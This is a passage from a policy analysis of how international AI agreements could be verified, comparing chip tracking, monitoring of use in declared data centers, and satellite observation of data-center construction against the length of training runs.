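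The reasoning depends on Plan A's approach to permitted research, in which governments let the supply of monitored chips grow very fast, to 60 billion H100e by 2034, while they hold back improvements in algorithms. Most of the progress made in the open would then come from added chips, which a covert project cannot copy the way it can copy a published algorithm. As the world's supply grew, a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e would fall from a 0.5 percent share to less than 0.01 percent. The stock itself would also shrink as chips wore out. If 10 percent failed each year and the project could not replace them, about 520,000 H100e would remain after ten years.

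The decade estimate is the time needed to reach a decisive advantage, but a treaty may forbid much less than that. At 40 percent utilization, the hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e would complete the example run in about 10 days and pass a limit of 10^27 FLOP in 19, so it could quickly defeat an agreement meant to prevent any model above that limit. The decade estimate is reassuring only to governments that could tolerate an illegal model as long as it didn't upset the balance of power.

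One critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* doubts that even this much is safe. He argues that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that regulating giant clusters would not prevent this. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow research on algorithms, and that most past progress depended on large amounts of computing power. If the critic is right, a hidden stock of chips of a given size becomes more dangerous every year, and tracking 99 percent of chips may not be enough.

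Another reader doubts that governments could slow progress in algorithms, because regulators would have to judge countless small technical changes and would often give way. He is more confident that governments could control chips, chip plants and EUV machines, because they are physical objects. He proposes destroying the plants and a large share of existing chips. He thinks intelligence services would have a better than 70 percent chance of discovering a covert project, and that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use.

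One of the scenario's authors replied that this could make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 chips gains little while its rivals legally run billions, but it might gain a great deal if they have dismantled theirs. A strict ban therefore leaves fewer chips to track, but fewer untracked chips would be enough to worry the other parties.

Critics have also asked what would happen after inspectors found a discrepancy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the plan, objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing power but offers no procedure for settling disagreements about how it is used. Missing chips would raise the same problem, because their owner could say that they failed, burned or never arrived. Arguing over such claims could then use up much of the time gained by tracking chips.

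### What hidden chips still need

Supporters of watching construction can reply that chips can't train a model until someone installs them. A stock large enough to finish a frontier run quickly also needs a very large site, with the power, cooling and staff to match.

The table below applies this reply to the estimates above. It assumes all the chips work in a single cluster at 40 percent utilization. The higher electricity figures use the earlier 1.3 kilowatts per H100, and the lower ones use 0.5 kilowatts per H100e, roughly the ratio planned for Abilene with newer chips.

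| Hidden stock | H100e | Time for 5×10^26 FLOP | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, low guess | 10,000 | 4 years | 5–13 MW |
| Epoch AI, low estimate | 290,000 | 50 days | 145–380 MW |
| MIRI, high guess | 500,000 | 29 days | 250–650 MW |
| Epoch AI, median | 660,000 | 22 days | 330–860 MW |
| AI Futures Project, median | 1,500,000 | 10 days | 750–1,950 MW |

xAI's Colossus, the world's leading AI cluster in March 2025, needed about 300 MW, as much power as 250,000 households use, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Most of the chip stocks in the table would therefore need a site at least as large. The smallest would fit into an ordinary industrial building, but its owner would have to keep the training run secret for four years. Size will become less useful for detection, since the same paper finds that computing power per watt has risen by about a third each year.

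Plans for data centers in western China suggest that even buyers of restricted chips may leave a record of where they intend to put them. Bloomberg found 39 projects that would need more than 14,000 servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that the operators named the chips in permit documents. The Decoder reported that about 70 percent of the planned capacity was for a single complex near the city of Yiwu in Xinjiang. These were plans, and Bloomberg found no direct evidence that anyone was buying the chips centrally. The operators had no reason to hide their plans from their own authorities, so a secret military project would be unlikely to disclose as much.

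Staff may be harder to hide than permits. A MIRI researcher estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. If dozens of them left to work for an unnamed employer in a remote province, intelligence services might notice. A state could avoid this by having its experts work on the hidden cluster remotely, but it would then have to conceal the connection too.

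The case for tracking construction is weakest for a large building that already has power. An aluminum smelter can draw several hundred megawatts, so a state could close one and use its power for a cluster. The chips would still need liquid cooling and a new internal network, but much of that work would happen indoors. Chip tracking would be more useful in this case, provided inspectors had counted the chips before they disappeared.

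An inventory can also narrow the search for a building. If inspectors know that 500,000 H100e are missing, analysts can begin with sites with at least 250 MW of power. This works only if the state keeps the chips together, and training spread over many small sites would weaken both approaches.

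## The case for monitoring use inside declared data centers

A company that already owns a large, lawful cluster can break a limit on training without buying chips or building anything. It has the electricity, the engineers and an ordinary reason to run the machines around the clock. The case for monitoring use assumes this is the most likely violation, because it needs the least preparation and involves the fewest outsiders. Nobody has measured how likely it is, but if Kokotajlo's figure of 99 percent for large data centers is right, most of the computing power that could break an agreement is in known buildings. Such a run requires no new construction, so the verifier has to detect it while the chips are working.

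Governments could prevent covert training by switching the chips off, but Scher and Thiergart think this might sacrifice a lot of economic value or disrupt critical services that rely on AI. They look for checks that let permitted computing continue while ruling out large training runs. Data centers whose chips are too few or too weak for such a run could be exempt from further checks once inspectors had confirmed their number and type. The exemption becomes riskier if developers learn to train one model across many small clusters.

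### Four claims and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND that has not gone through formal peer review, divides the task into four claims that a verifier has to confirm:

- The owner's reports describe what the chips really did.
- The reported work complies with the agreement.
- Known clusters did no large-scale work that the reports leave out.
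- Nobody has a large hidden cluster.

If all four are true, no large forbidden run can have taken place. The paper counts a run as large if it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. A violator will choose the route with the lowest risk of discovery, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

The paper then describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims by itself. Three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Published lists of contributors suggest how many people might know about a training run. OpenAI named 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. These three layers need little new technology, so governments could set them up quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. The number of people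 involved may also fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

The other three layers are technical. They use features inside the AI chips, network taps that record the data chips send one another, or sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use.

| Layer | Reports are true | Work complies | No unreported work | No hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Signed records of what the chips ran | Tests on the chips themselves | A complete set of signed records | Chips that refuse forbidden work |
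| Network taps | Comparison of traffic with the reports | Tests on separate, trusted chips | Search for unexplained traffic | Servers that refuse forbidden work |
| Physical sensors | Repetition of random parts of the work | Tests on separate, trusted chips | Compute accounting | Tracking of chips from the factory |

Much of this equipment does not yet exist in a form that rival states could trust. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, is already common, but current versions are unlikely to be robust, according to the RAND paper. If existing chips had to be replaced, four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The strongest network taps need redesigned hardware next to the chips and software that can infer a cluster's past activity from its traffic. The sensor layer needs tamper-proof enclosures and better models of how much time and power each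 kind of work takes. Some taps and sensors could be added to existing equipment, but precise measurement might require one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices.

### Checking a report

Suppose a developer reports that it spent a month training a permitted model. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random, repeats the segment of training between them on chips it trusts, and checks whether the results roughly match. If 100 of a run's 1,000 segments are false, repeating 30 segments has a 96 percent chance of including at least one false one and uses 3 percent of the run's original computing. If only ten are false, the chance falls to 26 percent, so this check gives weaker evidence about small parts of a run than about the bulk of it.

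For a verifier to run tests, the developer has to make its model, data and code available, and these are among its most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to protect them. While the chips run, equipment in the developer's data center produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that can later prove a file is the original without revealing its contents. The developer then sends the encrypted files to a neutral data center that both sides built and guard together. Computers there check the files against the commitments, run the verifier's tests, release only the results and delete the files.

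In a related, small-scale effort, the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. The tests used chip features that let two parties compute on private data without showing it to each other. A system for rival governments would have to withstand far more determined attempts to steal the data or falsify the result.

### Accounting for a month of computing

A set of true reports is not enough if the owner leaves a run out. Compute accounting compares how long a site's chips were active with how long the reported work should have taken them:

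chip-hours explained = reported FLOP / (maximum FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

A hypothetical site could supply 100 units of computing in a month if all its chips ran constantly at 40 percent utilization. Its owner reports 70 units, so the verifier must account for the other 30. Power meters show that the chips were idle or switched off for a fifth of the month, which explains 20 units. Lower utilization could innocently explain the remaining 10, because at 35 percent the chips would have done only 70 units of work in the time they were running.

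But 10 units of unreported training would leave the same gap. To tell the two apart, the verifier can repeat some of the reported work on similar chips and see how fast it runs. It can also compare the site's pattern of power use with the pattern the reported work should produce.

Utilization is the hardest number to establish. It ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. According to the RAND paper, there is no known simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements. A verifier who assumes too high a figure will raise false alarms about owners whose software is merely slow, while one who assumes too low a figure will mistake unreported work for inefficiency.

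A gap of 10 units matters more at larger sites and under lower compute limits. At a site with 500,000 H100s, it is about 5×10^25 FLOP a month, which is five times a limit of 10^25 FLOP but a twentieth of a limit of 10^27. At that rate, it would add up to the higher limit in about 19 months. With the two million H100e planned for Abilene, the same 10-unit gap would reach that limit in about five months, so the margin of error has to shrink as sites grow.

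### Whether the alarm comes in time

Owners could submit reports for checking every few months or every few days. The cost rises roughly in proportion to the frequency, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, so weekly checks would cost about 13 times as much as quarterly ones.

The table below assumes that a forbidden run starts just after a check, that the next check exposes it, and that the analysis takes five days. The third column adds the invented delays from the earlier example of 60 days for the dispute and 30 days for the response. The last column assumes an agreement that lets the verifier stop a cluster within five days of an alarm.

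| Time between checks | Alarm | Response after a dispute | Stop under a pause rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Day 95 | Day 185 | Day 100 |
| 30 days | Day 35 | Day 125 | Day 40 |
| 7 days | Day 12 | Day 102 | Day 17 |
| 1 day | Day 6 | Day 96 | Day 11 |

Monthly checks are fast enough for the 145-day run on 100,000 H100s, even if there is a dispute. The 29-day run on 500,000 H100s would end too soon unless the agreement combined weekly checks with a pause rule. A one-week run on all of Abilene's planned capacity would end too soon under every arrangement in the table.

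These results make the pause rule look essential, but governments may resist it. The RAND paper treats a pause as an emergency measure for extreme cases. A verifier with ambiguous evidence would normally first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious cluster more closely, and then demand more intrusive checks. Each step takes time, but pausing a cluster whose owner turns out to be innocent could cost a lot of money.

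States may even want slower checks. Harack and colleagues expect them to negotiate how long verification should lag behind the computing it covers, since a delay can ease their security concerns. A lag of 30 days would add 30 days to every figure in the table. Chips that block forbidden work would avoid the race, but engineers would first have to make them tamper-proof, which is a major technical problem.

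A late alarm still has some value. Inspectors would know who owns the building and could examine records of what its chips did. This evidence would be more direct than a photograph of a building site and might shorten the dispute.

### How close the tools are

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Equipment outside the AI chips, such as taps and sensors, might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take several years, because companies would have to develop them and then produce enough new chips to be a meaningful share of the world's supply.

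These estimates are expert judgments rather than test results. They allow for difficult conditions, including efficient training across many sites and rapid progress in algorithms. But researchers in this field often work together. Scher helped write the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage helped write both that report and the RAND paper, so agreement among their publications is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

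The five years also start only when governments or companies make a serious effort. The RAND paper lists $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of taps and secure enclosures, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider group of hardware projects. Both amounts are very small compared with the $32 billion cost of Abilene.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would remove the fast network between racks, which large training runs need much more than inference does. It would also record the remaining traffic, repeat samples of the work, and periodically wipe the racks' memory. Results from 2026 are mixed. In an initial test, the company Amodo Design took about 24 hours to provably wipe a rack, and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Repeating work exactly looks more practical. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that software that gives identical results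 every time adds about 5 percent to its computing costs.

### The sites nobody declares

Supporters of watching construction can reply that use monitoring covers only the clusters that owners have declared, so it depends on some other method to find the rest. Harack and colleagues accept this point and give satellites and intelligence services a crucial role in exposing undeclared sites. The RAND paper treats satellites as a supplement and relies more on chip tracking, locked hardware and informants.

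Governments that watch for hidden construction also need to monitor use inside declared data centers. Suppose use monitoring would catch 90 percent of forbidden runs in declared data centers, while the search for hidden sites would catch 34 percent, as in the earlier example of a careful builder. A violator would then build in secret and face a 34 percent risk of being caught. Raising the detection rate in declared data centers to 99 percent would not change that risk, so any additional money should go to the search. But if governments gave up use monitoring, the violator could train in a declared data center without building anything.

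Some of the work done for one method can be used for another. If owners declare a site before they build it, inspectors can plan where to put meters and cameras before the chips arrive. A chip count at the finished site then gives the 100 units that compute accounting starts from.

Inspectors' time is harder to share. AI chips often fail, and Harack and colleagues suggest that an inspector may have to oversee replacements to keep the monitoring trustworthy. While inspectors are watching repairs in a declared data center, they can't visit suspicious warehouses.

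Political consent may be even harder to get. Unlike satellite photography, use monitoring requires a government to accept jointly approved equipment in buildings that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military hardware. A government that has accepted meters in its declared data centers might cite that concession to refuse surprise visits elsewhere.

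How much an agreement relies on each method also depends on what it forbids. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a cap on the computing power each party owns requires only declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters, because the cap doesn't restrict what the chips compute. A limit on training runs also requires checks on how the chips are used. If governments wanted such a limit within a year, they could photograph construction and interview staff from the start, but would probably have to wait for much of the technical monitoring.

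## How long building takes and how long training takes

At recent American sites, the first cluster started running 16 to 33 months after land clearing began, so the usual estimate of one to two years is about right for a new site, if a little optimistic. That estimate is too long when the building already exists. xAI filled an empty factory with 100,000 chips in a little over four months, slightly less time than those chips would need for the example run of 5×10^26 FLOP. A violator can choose which kind of project to start, so the fastest cases matter more to a verifier than the average.

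### The stages of a build

| Stage | Recent duration | Overlap with other stages | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Eight months to two years or more | Design and ordering can go on meanwhile | Filings and announcements |
| Power request | Four years on average in the United States | Can run alongside every other stage | Utility records, later a substation |
| Groundwork | Two to three months | Crews can clear one area while building on another | Cleared land, from the first day |
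| Shell | Eight months to two years | Equipment can go in before the last roof is on | Foundations, then steel |
| Electrical and cooling equipment | Years from order to delivery, then five to nine months from finished roof to operation | Overlaps with the shell and the chips | Chillers, generators and transformers outdoors |
| Chips and network | About three months per building | Goes hall by hall while other work continues | Deliveries, and little else outdoors |
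| First operation | Up to seven months after a building looks finished | Other buildings keep going up | Heat and running generators |

The earliest signs of a data-center project appear in paperwork, before any land is cleared. The developer QTS presented its project in Fayetteville, Georgia, in August 2022 under the code name Project Excalibur, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the first land clearing there to 9 April 2023, eight months later. Other projects take much longer to reach land clearing. The research firm SemiAnalysis warns in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter* that more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data center. A government that builds in secret on its own land could skip most of the paperwork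 or keep it out of public registers.

The power request is usually the longest stage. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an American average of four years from the property firm JLL, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, a 100 MW connection takes seven years on average. In a model of data-center economics in Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, time to power matters more than any other factor.

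Developers cope with the wait for grid power by applying early, building in the meantime, or generating their own electricity. At least three of the seven Stargate sites planned for OpenAI will use on-site gas plants to avoid the queue, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Developers who depend on the utility can end up with a finished building and no power. Land clearing at Microsoft's SAT14 site in San Antonio was almost complete in February 2022, but the first two halls probably didn't start operating until July 2024 because the substation was late. Those halls drew only 19 MW, so a small site can take longer than a very large one. The SAT14 dates come from a copy of Epoch AI's data on the website Globaïa.

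A government that wanted a secret cluster could tell the utility to connect it first, but it would still need transformers. Lovely says most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large ones. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post from a data-center contractor, puts the wait at 128 to 144 weeks, and at 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects the circuits. Neither transformer estimate comes from a manufacturer or a government, but the two agree fairly well.

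Waits this long make it hard to explain how a site could be running after 16 months, unless the owner ordered the equipment before anyone cleared the land. Abilene was able to move quickly partly because it already had a 200 MW substation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* explains that the substation dated from 2022 and that an expansion in 2024 gave it enough capacity for the first two buildings. Gas turbines also reached the fast sites early. Several were in place for xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, a little over six months after land clearing, although crews hadn't fully connected them. Their arrival date doesn't show how long the company had waited for them. Orders for heavy equipment may therefore give a verifier an earlier warning than the building site does.

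Groundwork and the shell are easier to time. At Stargate Milam in Texas, crews began clearing land on 27 September 2025. Work on small sections of the foundation was under way 99 days later, and work on steel and roofing after 177 days (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*). Lovely gives 18 to 24 months for a data-center shell in most American markets, yet the whole first building at Abilene was running after 16 months. The largest AI developers evidently build faster than the market as a whole, partly because they repeat one design.

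Chips arrive while electricians are still working. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI considers three months long enough to install the first building's 50,000 Nvidia chips. Testing can take longer than installation. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that the cooling equipment and generators of Microsoft's first building there looked complete from above on 26 September 2025, but the building didn't start operating until 16 April 2026, nearly seven months later.

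### Epoch AI's build-time study

The best public measurements of construction time come from Epoch AI, which tracks large American campuses through three milestones. The first is the start of construction, marked by the earliest land clearing or building work shown in a satellite image or local permit. The second is first operation, marked by the earliest sign that a building is drawing power for its computers. The third is the date the campus reaches one gigawatt (GW) of facility power, even if more buildings are still to come.

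The middle milestone is the hardest to put a date on, because satellite images show roofs and fans rather than working chips. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, the researchers wait until they see it before counting the building as operating.

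The table applies the three milestones to the dates in Epoch AI's current records. The last column is the estimated IT power multiplied by an allowance for cooling and other services (1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others) from Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

| Site | Land clearing | First operation | Time between them | IT power at first operation | Time to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
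| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months | 239 MW | 16 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months | 103 MW | 29 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months | 398 MW | 25 months |
| Madison, Mississippi | October 2023 | June 2025 | 21 months | 284 MW | None planned |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 months | 321 MW | Not reached |
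| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 months | 369 MW | Not before 2027 |

Colossus 2 is an exception because xAI began with an existing building. The median for the other five is 21 months, and all of them except the two Microsoft sites fit the claim of one to two years. Reaching 1 GW takes longer. Epoch AI gives a median of two to two and a half years but warns that this rate is still unproven.

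People often confuse the time a data center takes to reach 1 GW with the time it takes to begin operating. Epoch AI reported in November 2025 that the sites it covered took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) described almost the same range as the time from construction to operation. A treaty should use the time to first operation, because a violator can start training before a site reaches 1 GW.

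Several dates in the table depend on the 150-day assumption. At New Carlisle, a campus Amazon built for Anthropic, the researchers concluded that the first seven buildings were running in June 2025 because all their roofs had been on for more than five months. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running there, which confirms that the campus was operating by October but not that it was in June. It therefore started operating between 16 and 20 months after land clearing, unless the buildings started even sooner than the assumption implies.

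Later buildings suggest that 150 days is fairly short. One roof at New Carlisle was complete on 10 May 2025, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists that building as operating on 23 December, 227 days later. Another took 178 days, and the estimate for two more was about nine months. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* also estimates nine months for the next pair of buildings in Mississippi. An extra three or four months of fitting out helps a verifier because the building is by then easier to recognize as a data center.

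The starting date is just as open to argument. DataCenterNews US's *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Satellite images show cleared land in February 2024, so the campus took either seven months or 16, depending on whose dates one uses. Companies have a reason to choose the later start, because it makes them look fast. A verifier can use the earlier one, because land clearing is visible in satellite images.

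Comparing forecasts with results is a separate way to check how predictable construction is. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five campuses to pass 1 GW during the first seven months of 2026. New Carlisle was about two months late, and Colossus 2 was four months late. Abilene, expected in July, needed all eight of its buildings to reach 1 GW and probably did so around 1 November. Fairwater Atlanta was still below 1 GW when its latest buildings opened in June. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, expected in May, had probably not reached 1 GW by the autumn.

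These were estimates of estimates, and the researchers revise them. In April 2026 they pushed back their dates for Abilene after Oracle wrote that only 200 MW was running there (Epoch AI's *Changelog*). But all five projects ran late, even though their owners had money and permits and did not try to keep the projects secret. A builder who also had to hide would face the same delays and others, such as those caused by using few contractors, but could ignore local objections and pay for night shifts.

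The study may still understate construction times, because its table includes only sites that already operate and so leaves out stalled projects. For example, Epoch AI notes that Microsoft paused the second phase in Wisconsin in January 2025. The median may rise as slower projects finish.

### Signs that construction is speeding up

*Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, covers many more projects than Epoch AI does. SynMax reviewed 138 American data centers scheduled to open in 2025, with a combined capacity of 9 GW. It found that the median build took five months less than its older data implied, and that large campuses were no slower to build than small ones. SynMax attributes the faster builds to standard modular designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary structures.

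This is a vendor's advertisement for its own forecasts, so it should be read with some caution. It gives the improvement but not the median, so the claim is hard to check against other data. SynMax also leaves extreme cases out of the median. The sample contains only projects due in 2025, and many announced projects never get that far. For 2026, developers had announced nearly 600 projects totaling more than 30 GW, but SynMax expected about 200 of them, totaling 10 GW, to materialize.

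Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* relays a Financial Times report that used images from the same company, SynMax, to predict that major projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies deny it. Both findings can be true, because builders can work faster than they used to and still fall behind an ambitious schedule.

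SynMax says in *Megawatt is the bottleneck* that it has never seen a project cancelled after land clearing. If that holds generally, land clearing is a reliable sign that somebody intends to finish a building, although it doesn't show what the building is for.

### Sites that took months

The most famous fast build is xAI's first Colossus cluster in Memphis. xAI's figure of 122 days, repeated in a report on AI by the investment firm BOND, covers the time from the start of work on the premises to completion. The cluster stands in a former Electrolux factory, so xAI did not have to clear land, pour foundations or build a shell. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* relays an incorrect description of the cluster as "erected from scratch".

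Satellite and other records give nearly the same result. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work, on a new road, to 24 April 2024. The equivalent of 25,000 H100s was running after 109 days and 100,000 after 131. Doubling the cluster to 200,000 took another 168 days, until 17 February 2025. The power supply lagged. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes temporary gas generation while the utility upgraded its supply in stages. Satellite images show the third substation complete only in February 2026, long after the chips it was meant to serve.

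A refit like Colossus should worry a verifier most because it skips the slow stages of construction. The remaining outdoor work was mostly on cooling and power equipment, and the interior work was out of sight. But Colossus also sets a rough limit on how fast a refit can go. An earlier example assumed that a violator with a hidden stock of 500,000 chips could refit a factory in 60 days, which is half the time xAI took with a fifth as many chips. If the refit took four months instead, the verifier would have two more months than in that example.

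xAI nearly repeated the feat at a larger scale. At Colossus 2, crews began clearing land beside an existing building on 28 February 2025, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first cluster of about 110,000 processors to 19 October, 233 days later. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports a shorter time of six months to reach 200 MW, from SemiAnalysis, compared with about 15 months for large clusters built by rivals such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI.

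The figures probably differ because they measure different things. Enough chillers for 200 MW stood outside after 192 days, and the cluster followed 41 days later. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* notes that, in its own data, there is a lag between a working data center and working chips. The Bisnow article also raised the possibility of reaching a gigawatt three months after the first 200 MW, but it took about eight months.

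Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, combines weatherproof tents, rented space and traditional data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. SynMax dates land clearing at a Meta tent project, probably the same one, to 27 April 2025 and the first structures to 22 June, 56 days later. It ranks the project as the fastest in its 2025 data but doesn't say when the first chips began running.

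Baxtel's *Meta*, a page in a data-center directory, cites city permits that show work on the southern row of tents starting between April and August 2025. Epoch AI reports that infrared drone video showed warm roof vents on four of those six tents on 31 August 2026, 16 months after the earliest start. The tents may have been running for many months by then, so the video gives only an upper limit on the build time. Tents clearly shorten the shell stage, but there's no good public evidence that they make the whole build as fast as converting a factory.

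Smaller conversions can be slow too. Core Scientific agreed in June 2024 to rebuild a data center in Dalton, Georgia, for the cloud company CoreWeave, and expected to have it running in the first half of 2025. The pad was clear in May 2025, and Globaïa lists the building as operating by 20 February 2026. The project, which holds about 32,000 H100e, took more than 20 months from contract to operation. xAI's speed therefore shows what a rich and impatient owner can achieve, and ordinary conversions may take several times as long. A state that has decided to break a treaty is probably more like xAI than Core Scientific.

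### China

Very few construction dates are public for data centers in China. The most useful are for Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, where the company refitted existing buildings for AI. On 23 July 2024, new chillers were being installed on three of the buildings. By 17 September 2025, 421 days later, cooling and a large substation appeared to be in place. Globaïa lists all six buildings as finished by 3 January 2026, with an estimated 169 MW of IT power and about 32,000 H100 equivalents.

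Based on these dates, Alibaba took three to four times as long as xAI to install a third as much computing power. But satellite photographs of Zhangbei are infrequent, so each stage may have finished well before the photograph that shows it. Alibaba may also have been waiting for chips rather than builders, since American export rules restrict which chips it can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's cluster at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, which also suggests that chips are a tighter constraint than construction.

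We can't infer from a single refit how fast a Chinese ministry could build if it had the chips in storage. A verifier should probably plan for a speed close to the American record, because the work needs electricians, pipes and transformers rather than rare technology.

### How long the runs take

Dated photographs show how long building takes, but there is very little evidence of how long training takes, since a finished run leaves no mark on the landscape and developers treat its details as trade secrets. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that linking its Fairwater sites will let jobs finish "in just weeks instead of several months". This is a marketing claim about future work rather than a measurement of an actual run, but it indicates that several months is normal for the largest jobs on a single site.

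The length of a training run can be calculated if there is an outside estimate of its total computation. The example run is the size of Grok 4, xAI's main model of 2025, and Colossus had 200,000 H100e from February of that year. If xAI used all of them at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, the computation took about 72 days. It could have taken 36 days at 8-bit precision, or 145 days at 16-bit precision on half the cluster.

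Outsiders generally lack firm figures for the total computation, number of chips and utilization used to train the leading models of 2026. Any published length for these training runs would be a guess, so the best one can do is follow the trends.

The computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. The record for computing capacity at a single data center has grown more slowly, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If both trends continue and developers change nothing else, each year's largest training run will take about 1.5 times as long as the previous year's. A run of 72 days in 2025 would become one of about 110 days in 2026 and 165 in 2027.

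A separate extrapolation gives a similar result. Epoch AI expected in late 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. If training compute grew fivefold a year for two years from Grok 4's level, it would reach 1.25×10^28 FLOP, which would take 2.5 million H100e about 145 days at the same utilization.

Developers can avoid longer runs, however, by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs already use, or by joining several sites, as Microsoft is doing. A company racing competitors also has a reason to keep runs short, because its chips and methods become outdated during a long one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found slower growth in cluster performance up to March 2025, about 2.5 times a year, so the pressure towards longer runs may be stronger than more recent data suggest. Two to five months seems a reasonable assumption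 for a frontier run, with considerable uncertainty at both ends.

The time needed to train a model that only has to exceed a fixed limit keeps falling. Epoch AI currently counts about 1.02 million H100e in Abilene's eight buildings. Dividing the site's 8-bit speed by an H100's 16-bit speed would give twice that figure. The whole site could complete the example run in about two weeks at 16-bit precision, or one week at 8-bit. In 2024, the same run would have taken the world's largest cluster nearly five months.

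### Work before and after the main run

A developer needs the cluster for more than one run. Researchers first train many small models to choose the design, the data and the settings. A broken chip usually delays the main run only briefly, because the software can go back to the last checkpoint, but a bad choice of data may not show up for weeks and can force the team to start again. After the main run comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and software adjusts the model's parameters according to how well it did.

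Companies don't publish how they divide their computing among these activities. Suppose the main run uses a third of all the computation for a model. A project with a 72-day run would then occupy the cluster for 217 days. If a secret site has to do all this work, the verifier has five more months to detect it from engineers' movements, heat from the machines or someone talking.

A careful violator can avoid much of this, though. Small experiments fit on small clusters, and a state with a lawful AI industry can do them openly, since an agreement that limits large runs would presumably allow small ones. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, which needs less communication between chips than the main run does. A developer could spread this work over several buildings or present it as inference in a declared data center. The hidden site would then only have to handle the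 main run. It seems safer for a verifier to plan on the length of that run alone and to treat any further activity as an extra chance to detect the site.

Building and training can also overlap. Large campuses open one building at a time, and the first can train a model while the rest are still under construction. Abilene's first building had about 127,000 H100e when it opened on 26 September 2025. At 40 percent utilization, it could have completed the example run in 114 days, by mid-January 2026. Only two of the eight buildings were operating at that point, and the last two were more than nine months away. Analysts who assumed the site was not yet in use because construction was continuing would have missed the whole run.

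### Build time compared with run time

The warning that construction gives, relative to the length of training, depends on the model as well as the site. The first ratio below compares build time with the time the project's added chips would take to complete the example run of 5×10^26 FLOP, and it suits an agreement with a fixed limit. The second compares build time with a 90-day run whatever the size of the cluster, because owners of bigger clusters usually train bigger models. Build time runs from the first visible work to the first operation, except for the first extension, where it starts at the completion of the original 100,000 chips. Utilization is 40 percent throughout.

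| Project | Build time | Example run | Ratio | Ratio with a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site: Abilene, first building | 483 days | 114 days | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| New site: Fairwater Wisconsin, first building | 1,007 days | 32 days | 31 | 11 |
| Existing building with new outdoor plant: Colossus 2 | 233 days | 52 days | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Converted factory: Colossus 1 | 131 days | 145 days | 0.9 | 1.5 |
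| Extension inside an existing building: Colossus 1 | 168 days | 145 days | 1.2 | 1.9 |
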